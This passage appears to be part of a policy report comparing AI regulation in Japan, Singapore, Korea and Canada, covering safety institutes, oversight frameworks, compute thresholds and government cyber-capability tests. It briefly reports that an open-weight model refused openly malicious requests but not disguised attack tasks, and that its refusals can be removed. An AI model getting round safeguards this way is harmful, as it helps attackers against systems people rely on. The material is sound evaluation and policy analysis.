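### The AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, nine months before Korea's. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) describes it as a public third-party body that examines AI as a neutral expert. The institute studies evaluation standards and methods and works with institutes abroad, including on joint tests. Its best-known publications are a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and a guide to red-team testing.

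The institute had about 30 staff when the LDP's AI subcommittee called for 60 as a first step. Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, the size of Britain's institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. The LDP members wanted every ministry to lend staff and the institute to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The July plan promises more technical staff but gives no number.

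Under the plan, the institute is to evaluate frontier models with national security in mind, measure their hacking ability, and share information in a crisis. The LDP subcommittee went further in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), calling for developers around the world to commission the institute to test their models before release and for cooperation agreements with the leading firms. That would give Japan the early access that the director of Korea's institute still hopes for. But developers would take part voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory right to see a model because the AI Promotion Act doesn't mention it.

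### Will experts define "high-impact" models?

Several English-language pages include advice that companies wait for a definition of "high-impact" AI. Tech Jack Solutions, for example, expected an "Expert Investigation Team" to propose one under the Act in the third quarter of 2026, and described the Act's most demanding provisions as on hold until then.

That is wrong about the current law. Neither the Act nor the July plan uses "high-impact" as a category, and the Act has no demanding provisions that would apply to one. An Expert Panel on AI Strategy does exist, and the plan assigns it to advise on revisions.

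The claim is partly true, though, because a working group under the panel has begun to describe which models new duties should cover. The group first met on 28 October 2026 to consider changing the Act. Its outline of 18 November, summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) in *AI法見直しの骨子案*, defines coverage by capability. The duties would fall on providers whose AI could play a central role in causing serious harm through cyberattacks, weapons terrorism or its own unexpected behaviour. The group would consider leaving out specialised systems with little such risk. The provider's AI would also need a certain level of use in Japan, wherever the provider is based. The outline gives no numbers for capability or use, so the group has yet to settle the hardest part of the definition.

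### When a firm refuses

Critics of the 2025 Act asked what would happen if a company refused to cooperate. According to the working group's outline, the government has carried out studies under Article 16, and some businesses did not cooperate. The group did not name them or describe the studies.

This admission damages the case for cooperation more than any outside criticism, because the Act depends on information. If a firm won't answer questions, officials can't give it useful guidance or shame it over facts they don't have. The working group added that new risks had become more pressing in 2026 and that the EU and California already put duties on developers. In June, members of the government's own Regulatory Reform Council had argued more broadly that modernising rules for AI should include new or stricter ones where the risk justifies them, with better enforcement (Ochiai, Nakamuro,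 Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026, *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*).

Much of the original approach remains. The working group still thinks it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such, or to cover every AI risk in one law. Existing laws and guidelines would remain the normal response, and the new duties would apply only where existing law is inadequate. The group calls its penalties "indirect" because a provider that neglected safety would face one only if it then ignored the government's request for a report or its recommendation to act.

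The outline would put five things into law:

- a duty to take safety measures;
- a duty to report serious harm and to answer official requests for information;
- power for the government to make recommendations and issue orders;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order;
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

The list suggests that a firm could be punished for failing to report a serious incident on its own initiative, but the group's explanation of "indirect" penalties mentions only firms that ignore a request. This matters for frontier risk because, if the explanation prevails, a developer could keep quiet about an accident and risk a penalty only after officials learned of it some other way.

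On 27 November the panel outlined a bill that the government wants to submit to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Jiji believes the bill is aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Loss of control is one of the threats behind the bill, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals. Japan set the same maximum fine and prison term in 2020 for defying an order of its privacy commission. The maximum fine is lower than California's, which is $1 million.

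Developers gave the working group conflicting advice. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima scheme to count towards any legal duty, and one evaluation to be valid in several countries. Google warned against a rigid approach and against any duty that applies before release. It wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that builds Japanese-language models, worried that rules that did not reach foreign providers would burden only the domestic firms that complied.

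Google's limit would suit copyright disputes better than frontier AI risks, because a near miss is often the best warning officials get. Under the group's own broader wording, the government would collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur.

Japan's outline also differs from Korea's approach to companies that build on someone else's model. Under Korea's draft notice, all the safety duties can pass to a company that modifies a model heavily enough. The Japanese group thinks the upstream provider should take the safety measures, and it is wary of putting the same duties on a firm that merely builds a compliant model into its product.

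The word "provider" weakens the outline, which, like Korea's Article 32, seems to apply only to firms that offer AI to others. It may therefore not cover a model that its developer is still testing. If such a model attacked a Japanese hospital, the developer might not have to report the attack to the government, even under the amended law.

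## Singapore: voluntary frameworks and risk judged by each organisation

Singapore has no general AI statute, and none of its official texts defines a legal category of high-risk AI. The government publishes voluntary frameworks to help organisations judge the risk of their own systems, and makes binding rules only for particular fields, such as medical devices and elections. The duties it added in 2026 fall on organisations that might be attacked with the help of the most capable models, whereas the duties Japan is drafting fall on the developers.

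### Guidance before legislation

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls its policy a "practical and balanced approach", with guardrails and space for innovation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes most of the country's voluntary AI frameworks. In June 2023 Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA director, told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI for the time being. Officials wanted to see how people used the technology first.

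The policy makes sense for a small, open economy. Many foreign companies run their Asian business from Singapore and could move it elsewhere, so an unusual rule could hurt its economy more than a large market's. Officials prefer to work out good practice with companies, build tests for it and help write the international standards that larger countries may later adopt. They launched the 2019, 2020 and 2026 frameworks at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where much of the audience was foreign.

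### Probability and severity

The IMDA, under the name Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), issued the first general framework in January 2019 and the current edition a year later. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) applies to organisations of any size, in any sector, that deploy AI at scale. It excludes companies that are only updating off-the-shelf software that now contains AI.

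Its best-known part is a method for deciding how closely people should supervise an AI's decisions. PDPC distinguishes three degrees of oversight:

- **In the loop:** the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to suggest a diagnosis.
- **Over the loop:** the AI acts while a person monitors it and can take over.
- **Out of the loop:** the AI acts and nobody can override it.

To choose a level of human oversight, an organisation estimates the probability and severity of harm from a decision. Each estimate can be high or low, so a decision falls into one of four categories. PDPC also suggests considering whether the harm is physical, whether it can be reversed, and whether human review is feasible, since in high-speed trading, for example, it is not. In a safety-critical system, a person should be able to take control or, failing that, the system should be able to shut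 down safely.

PDPC's example is an online shop that recommends food to customers based on what they have browsed and bought. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop can make recommendations without a human in the loop, though it should review that choice regularly.

The judgement is harder for a bank that uses software to screen loan applicants. Suppose the bank wants quicker decisions and defines the main harm as refusing someone who would have repaid. Severity is high, since a family refused a loan can lose a home. To estimate probability, the bank runs the software on the records of 10,000 past borrowers who repaid, and the software rejects 300, or 3%. PDPC gives no cut-off and does not assign a degree of oversight to each combination of severity and probability, so the bank has to decide whether 3% is high and how much oversight to use. It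 might reasonably let the software approve loans alone and send every proposed refusal to an officer, since the harm it has defined comes only from refusals.

Another bank using the same software, with the same 3% error rate, could consider that rate low and only spot-check refusals. Neither bank would have broken a rule. Unlike a list of fields, this method makes a company think about what could go wrong in its own business, but an applicant cannot tell in advance how much protection to expect.

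The method also works poorly for frontier risk, because it measures harm to the person or organisation that a decision is about. If a criminal uses a company's chatbot to write malware, the company has made no decision about the victim. PDPC expressly left out catastrophic failure caused by cyberattacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. The omission was understandable in January 2020, when the framework's foreword gave GPT-2 as an example of a next-generation text generator.

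### What the 2024 framework asks of model developers

The 2020 framework was mainly for companies that use AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) adds advice for the companies that build the underlying models. Its examples of these models are GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and LLaMA, all American. The IMDA set up the foundation to develop open-source testing tools.

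The framework covers nine areas, from training data to research on alignment. Developers should follow common safety practices in training and publish a summary of each model's data, test results, known risks and intended uses. They should also give outsiders a way to report weaknesses, report serious incidents and have third parties test their models. The framework proposes that developers and deployers agree in advance on how to divide responsibility, as cloud providers do with their customers.

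Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI recommends that developers of the most advanced models be more open with governments, and suggests that policymakers could set risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. Singapore has not set such a threshold. The framework is voluntary, so a developer breaks no Singaporean rule by failing to publish a label or report incidents, although the advice resembles much of what California later required.

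### Agents: access, autonomy and reversibility

An AI agent can change things as well as give answers, so its risk depends heavily on what its owner allows it to do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists three main factors: the scope of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how much the agent decides for itself.

The scope of the harm an agent can cause depends mostly on its tools and permissions. An agent confined to an isolated test environment can do little damage. One that can read a company's database can leak it, and one that can also write to the database can corrupt it. The IMDA singles out agents that operate a whole computer and browser, because they can do almost anything a person at the keyboard could.

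An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how people are involved in its work. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At higher levels, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest level, it needs no approval, though people may check its work afterwards.

A travel company could apply this to an agent that handles cancelled flights. Reading a booking changes nothing, so the agent could do it freely. Moving a passenger to another flight is reversible for a few hours, so the company might let the agent do it and check a sample each day. A refund is hard to get back, so a person would have to approve any refund above, say, 200 Singapore dollars. The agent doesn't need to see passengers' passport scans, so the company would block access to them.

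The IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, four months after the original, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. It added the complexity of the system and the use of third-party products to the risk factors. As a check on human approval, it also advised companies to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. The same figures would help with the Korean problem of the loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends.

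The IMDA wrote this advice for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and not for laboratories testing unreleased models. The framework would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone in Singapore about the Hugging Face break-in.

### Binding rules in particular fields

Singapore does legislate against harms that officials can describe precisely. In October 2024 Parliament banned realistic fake content that shows an election candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban runs from the start of the formal election period until polls close. It covers edited footage as well as AI output, so nobody has to prove which tool made a video. A social media company that ignores an order to remove such content faces a fine of up to 1 million Singapore dollars.

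The Health Products Act covers medical software. The Health Sciences Authority sorts medical devices, including AI that diagnoses disease, into four risk classes and must register all but the lowest-risk devices before companies can sell them. These classes are the closest Singaporean law comes to a high-risk category for AI, but they cover all medical devices and none is specific to AI.

Cybersecurity rules bind the owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power and water. All of them must obtain the Cyber Trust mark, a security certificate, by the end of 2027 (Cyber Security Agency [CSA], 2026). In late 2026, the agency will also release a new code of practice for these owners and another for cloud services (GovInsider, *Singapore to hold senior management of CIIs responsible for future breaches*, 2026). Under the code for owners,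 boards will be directly accountable for cyber resilience (Computer Weekly, *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape*).

### What counts as material risk in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, comes closest to supervising AI in general within one sector. It issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and every kind of AI, but none applies yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on AI life-cycle controls, staff and resources start a year later.

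Institutions scale their controls to how material a risk is, and they make that assessment themselves. The November 2025 draft gave them three dimensions to consider:

- **Impact:** how much the AI could affect the institution, its customers and others.
- **Complexity:** how novel or hard to understand the technology is.
- **Reliance:** how far the institution depends on the AI, and how much it lets the AI do without human involvement.

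A bank might use a simple formula to refuse loans automatically and a large language model to summarise internal meetings. The formula scores low on complexity but high on impact and reliance. The language model scores high on complexity, but a bad summary does little harm if its readers were at the meeting. The bank should therefore put more effort into controlling the formula, even though the language model is far more capable and is the only one of the two that a compute threshold might cover.

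*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the final guidelines keep the "risk-proportionate" approach, which respondents to the consultation strongly supported. Boards and senior managers must set limits on how much AI risk the institution accepts.

These guidelines avoid the gap that Kang Ji-won found in Korea's act, where a bank that uses its own AI internally may not count as an operator. MAS supervises a bank because it is a bank, whether or not it provides AI to anyone. Institutions also stay accountable for AI that third parties develop or run, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

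Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when assessing that institution's risk. Banks also need to stay on good terms with MAS because it licenses them, so it has much more influence over a bank than the IMDA has over a software startup. Neither the guidelines nor MAS's assessments give a rejected applicant a right to sue.

Singapore's general and financial texts therefore leave the classification to someone other than the legislature.

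| Text | Who judges the risk | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 framework | The organisation using the AI | Probability and severity of harm from a decision |
| 2024 generative AI framework | Mostly the model's developer | No fixed test; suggests that governments could set thresholds |
| 2026 agents framework | The organisation deploying the agent | Wide scope of action, autonomy, irreversible actions |
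| MAS guidelines | The financial institution, under supervision | Impact, complexity and reliance, in the 2025 draft |

### Testing tools and the safety institute

Singapore's testing tools mostly examine products. AI Verify, which the IMDA launched in 2022, combines software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of a company's procedures. Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, tests language models and includes red-teaming. A newer Starter Kit tests applications built on language models for problems such as invented facts and leaks of personal data. The IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents.

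A bank can use these tools to test whether its customer-service bot reveals account details, but it has neither the staff nor much reason to test whether the model behind the bot can hack into a power station.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is better placed to study frontier risk. In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the institute. It researches how to test models and design them safely, and takes part in joint tests with institutes abroad. As a university centre, it has no power to demand a model from a developer or delay a release.

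The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of research topics, is the country's most direct statement on frontier risk. It came out of a meeting Singapore hosted in April 2025 for more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from Chinese institutions and the leading American laboratories. It covers three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The topics include tests for dangerous capabilities and research on loss of control, which the IMDA's product tests do not aim to cover. It also argues that rival companies and countries have good reason to share some of this research, since an accident would hurt all of them. It is not binding, but American and Chinese researchers would have found it harder to produce such a document together in Washington or Beijing.

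### The 2026 warnings about highly capable models

In April 2026 the government began to treat frontier models as an immediate security problem. CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 15 April, warned that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a weakness and write an attack from months to hours. The agency had seen no sign of such misuse at that point. It advised organisations to fix serious flaws in internet-facing systems, require multi-factor authentication for administrators, disconnect exposed test systems, and use AI to look for their own weaknesses. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the advisory is non-binding, and suggests that organisations still document the steps they take.

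MAS wrote to financial institutions two days later. Anthropic had just given a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find software flaws on its own, and OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.4 tuned for cyber defence. MAS expected other developers to follow and warned that access might not stay restricted, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026). MAS wanted institutions to check whether they could repair flaws as fast as AI can now find them, and to keep backups that an intruder cannot alter.

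On 5 May the government told Parliament that the Cyber Security Agency had written to the boards and senior executives of critical infrastructure owners, who had to carry out urgent security reviews, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). MAS and the banking association then set up a taskforce with the three big local banks, the stock exchange and two payment and clearing companies. The taskforce runs trials of AI for cyber defence and is writing guidance on AI-enabled attacks, Xinhua's *Singapore sets up AI taskforce to bolster financial sector against cyber threats* (2026) reports.

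By 30 June the Cyber Security Agency no longer described the danger as hypothetical. It reported that attackers had misused OpenClaw, an open-source agent tool, to breach software development systems at scale. A few weeks earlier the IMDA had added OpenClaw to its agents framework as a case study in responsible deployment. The two accounts are compatible because the IMDA was advising careful owners, but its advice does nothing to stop criminals from misusing the tool.

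All of these measures rely on possible victims to defend themselves, and none requires Anthropic or OpenAI to test a model, report an incident or give Singapore early access. Singapore Law Watch reported that, after the April advisories, Singapore's agencies still had no direct access to one of the frontier models under discussion. The minister K. Shanmugam pointed out that many frontier companies have engineers in Singapore and said agencies work closely with them. This cooperation is useful, but a company can end it.

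Defence is still a reasonable priority for a country that cannot stop a foreign laboratory from training a model, and once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. But the advisories deal only with cyberattacks. A hospital can do little to prepare for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so a policy built on defence is much less useful against that risk.

### Who follows voluntary guidance

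One objection to Singapore's voluntary frameworks is that only careful companies follow them. Voluntary reporting in California and voluntary cooperation in Japan were both patchy.

Singapore's officials can answer that the frameworks do not replace the law. PDPC warns that adopting its framework does not excuse anyone from existing laws. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignored the advice on payments would still be accountable to customers whose money its agent lost. Voluntary frameworks are also quick to change. The IMDA revised its agents framework in four months, while Korea is still drafting amendments to its act.

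The speed is an advantage. The argument for relying on existing law is weaker for frontier risk, because courts can award damages only after the harm occurs and the developer may be abroad.

The evidence that organisations use these frameworks consists mainly of named examples. According to Computer Weekly, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, used the probability-and-severity matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose the over-the-loop approach. The agents framework includes case studies from the bank OCBC, Google, Tencent and Workday. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) reports that 24 industry partners helped MAS write a toolkit for managing AI risk. These are mostly large firms with compliance departments, and they volunteered to appear. Their participation is good evidence that the advice is practical, but ordinary firms may behave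 differently.

In cybersecurity, where uptake has been counted, just over 800 organisations held at least one certificate under Cyber Essentials, the Cyber Security Agency's basic scheme, by early 2026. Singapore has more than 300,000 enterprises, though many are tiny and may not need a certificate. The agency made the Cyber Trust mark, its more demanding certificate, compulsory for owners of critical infrastructure.

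## Do the definitions catch dangerous capabilities?

The four sets of rules are easier to compare by applying them to the same three AI systems than by reading their wording side by side.

One is a hiring tool that an employer buys to score CVs, with a recruiter approving every rejection. Another is a foreign frontier model with strong hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which runs on the developer's computers and which customers use through an online interface. The last is a capable open-weight model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that somebody has downloaded and runs on local machines. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one example. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of Korea's threshold.

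| | Hiring tool | Foreign frontier model | Open-weight model run locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea's act | Probably not: the statute names hiring, but the ministry's guideline counts only fully automated hiring, and here a recruiter signs. | Probably: a model this strong is likely to pass 10^26 operations and meet the other two conditions of Article 32. | No: the model fails the compute condition, so Article 32 does not apply however well the model hacks. |
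| Japan's act | No: the act has no risk categories, so applicants depend on other laws. | Not yet: the developer must only cooperate, but the November 2026 outline would cover a model that could play a central role in a serious cyberattack. | Not yet: the outline has no compute threshold, but it requires a certain level of use in Japan, and downloaded copies are hard to count. |
| Singapore's frameworks | Advice only: the employer should weigh how likely and how serious a wrong rejection is. | No: the 2026 advisories tell likely victims to repair their systems and ask nothing of the developer. | Advice only: the guidance on agents is for organisations that deploy the model, and a criminal will ignore it. |
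| Canada's amended bill | Yes: recruitment was in the first class, and the schedule had no test of seriousness that might have excluded a minor tool. | Yes: the developer would have needed precautions against misuse and an outside assessment, though not a hacking test as such. | Unclear: the definition had no compute threshold, but a company that published only weights could have argued that it offered no complete system. |

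Canada's bill would have covered the most, mainly because its definitions were so broad.

The Korean answer for the frontier model is only "probably" because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips and electricity. The LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos, assuming about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their capacity. This is a plausible guess based on a typical large run, not leaked data. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could do 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, that site could pass Korea's threshold in about six days.

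Open-weight models are the case all four countries handle worst. The US has a similar gap, since its voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly covers only closed models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The omission matters because models trained with less computing are not reliably weak.

### How well compute predicts ability

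Compute and ability are correlated. When developers don't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI uses this correlation to estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It compared only models of similar efficiency, and it excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the correlation may be different for them.

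*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) writes the relationship as

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's measured ability, F is its training compute, and k is how much ability extra compute buys within one family of models built by the same recipe. The term b stands for everything else, such as better data and better algorithms. Suppose an old recipe reaches a certain score with compute F₁ and a newer one reaches it with F₂. Setting the two equal gives

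log(F₁ ÷ F₂) = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ k

so every improvement in b lowers the compute needed for the same ability. A compute threshold measures F and ignores b.

*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would, a year from now, take about 3 × 10^25 at the slowest rate and less than 2 × 10^24 at the fastest. A government can lower its threshold to keep up, but the paper argues that regulating by compute would become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics chip.

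Epoch AI's figures show the shift in released models. GPT-5.5 scores 8 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
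| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Of the models compared, only Grok 4 passes Korea's compute threshold. Kimi K2.5 matched its index score within seven months using about a ninetieth of the compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-4 by 20 points using a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", but even if the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The error ranges on the scores are about ten points wide, so the order of the last four models means little. The index measures general ability, not danger.

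### Other ways to gain ability

Distillation is one reason small training runs can produce strong models. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability without a second expensive training run. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this separates the abilities of the model in use from the original training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main calculation for a related reason, as its purpose is to measure how compute and ability are linked at the frontier.

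Developers can also use computing power after the main training run. A short round of further training can teach a model to reason for longer, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this can take extremely little computing for the gain in performance. The model then uses more computing each time it answers a question. Korea's draft notice counts fine-tuning towards the total, but computing used to answer questions isn't training. The paper suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better, though still imperfect, measure of ability. Regulators would find this measure awkward to use because people who download a model decide how long it reasons.

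For a while, these less compute-intensive methods changed what the largest companies did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for its main training run. But GPT-4.5, a very large model, had disappointed, and GPT-5 was smaller than the pattern implied. Korea's 10^26 threshold, applied in August 2025, would probably have covered Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, which was at least as capable.

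The estimate for Mythos suggests that companies have since resumed very large training runs. That fits a pattern in which the first company to reach a new ability uses an enormous amount of compute and others reach it several months later with much less. A compute threshold is fairly good at identifying the first company but bad at identifying the followers, which are often the ones that publish their weights.

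### Counting the models

Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 operations as of mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below the line but couldn't rule out. It estimated that two models, Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. No comparable count exists for late 2026. Epoch AI's table of scores from May gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

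The best available substitutes are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and run length, then assumed that the sizes of other models would be distributed below it in the proportions seen since 2010. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and 235 for 2030 (61 and 528). It included only publicly known, notable models and treated later versions built on the same main run as one, so a regulator that counts every version would find more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

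A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and misses more dangerous ones as algorithms improve. Moving it helps with only one of these problems. To cover Kimi K2.5, Korea would have to lower its threshold to about 5 × 10^24, which would also cover GPT-4, a 2023 model that scores 22 points lower and that few people would now call dangerous.

Outside estimates can also differ on whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below Korea's threshold. According to Park, Epoch's database put it at 3.8 × 10^26 by March 2026, well above the threshold.

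### Choi Dae-seon's objection

On 1 October 2026 Korea's presidential AI committee held a seminar on calls to slow AI development. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued there that Korea's two categories, high-impact AI and compute-based advanced AI, are inadequate for managing frontier models, whose range of uses and unpredictability are growing fast. He wanted the government to consider technical and legal responses (Seo Hyo-bin 서효빈, 2026, *안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수*, iNews24).

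The evidence supports him on both categories. The list of fields misses general models because they belong to no field until somebody uses them. The compute category misses models like Kimi K2.5, which gain ability without crossing the threshold. His point about unpredictability is harder to turn into a better law, because a rule based on tests can also miss unexpected abilities.

Lee Han-wool, a vice-president of the security company AIM Intelligence, told the same seminar that Korea needs to be able to evaluate and control models on its own while it pursues international cooperation. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean model builder Upstage, thought Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and then consider safety measures in line with global trends. Under Kim's approach, Korea would depend on its present definitions for years.

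### Why a government might keep a compute threshold

A compute threshold still has several advantages. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so they can prepare, and governments can ask for safety work before the model exists. Developers also have little room to dispute the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of, whereas a compute rule can require care before uncontrollable abilities emerge.

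The threshold of 10^26 operations also burdens few firms. Park notes that, as of spring 2026, no Korean model had reached it and only a few American models were thought to have.

A country with few testers can set a training compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, without hiring anyone. But it then has to trust the developer's own figure or an outside estimate that may be several times too high or too low. It also can't tell when the threshold is out of date unless somebody is testing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that an expert panel regularly revise thresholds and that regulators have the power to change them quickly. Korea can change its threshold by decree, without going back to the National Assembly.

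### What a capability test involves

Two government bodies tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. Their work shows the uses and limits of capability testing.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model 70 separate security tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also ran models through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on the separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well in the simulated network as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

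CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used different tests. In one, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could on a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw. GLM-5.2 got 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and AISI found the same match on its own tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a later version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The three groups got similar results from different tests, which is good evidence that people can measure hacking ability well enough for a legal rule.

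These tests assess the harm itself, whether a model gained its skill from a huge training run, from distillation or from thinking for longer, so they would catch the models that Article 32 misses. They also show when safeguards offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks and weren't described that way, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

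These tests have practical weaknesses. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about anything but cyber ability. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Scores also depend on small choices in how a test is run. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

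Who runs the test matters more. Z.ai described its model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. Z.ai was selling the model and had reason to rate it highly. A developer that could avoid legal duties with a low score would have the opposite incentive, which is a problem for Korea, where developers assess their own models.

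One attempt at AISI's network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with either came to less than $1,000. The larger expense is paying people who can build such a network and judge the results.

Access is the other obstacle. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which the public versions don't allow and Korea's institute has no power to demand. CAISI needed no such permission for GLM-5.2, which it downloaded and ran on rented servers. It is therefore easier for a small country to test the downloadable models that a compute threshold overlooks than the closed models that the threshold covers.

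### What a rule based on tested ability would need

A legislature would first have to name the dangerous abilities and set a threshold for each. "Can carry out cyberattacks" is too vague, since even weak models can write a phishing email. A firmer threshold, based on AISI's network, could be completing a 32-step attack in at least three of ten attempts. The law would also have to specify how much computing a model can use per attempt, because a model may get further with more. And somebody would have to replace the tests regularly, since developers could train on any test that became public.

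It would also need:

- a cheap first filter, because nobody can test every model;
- a right to test closed models before release, including versions without safeguards;
- independent testers, or at least checks on the developer's own results;
- fresh tests after major updates, and after any cheap method appears that makes existing models stronger;
- an official who decides that a model qualifies, and a court or panel where the developer can object;
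- a default rule for dangers that have no reliable test yet.

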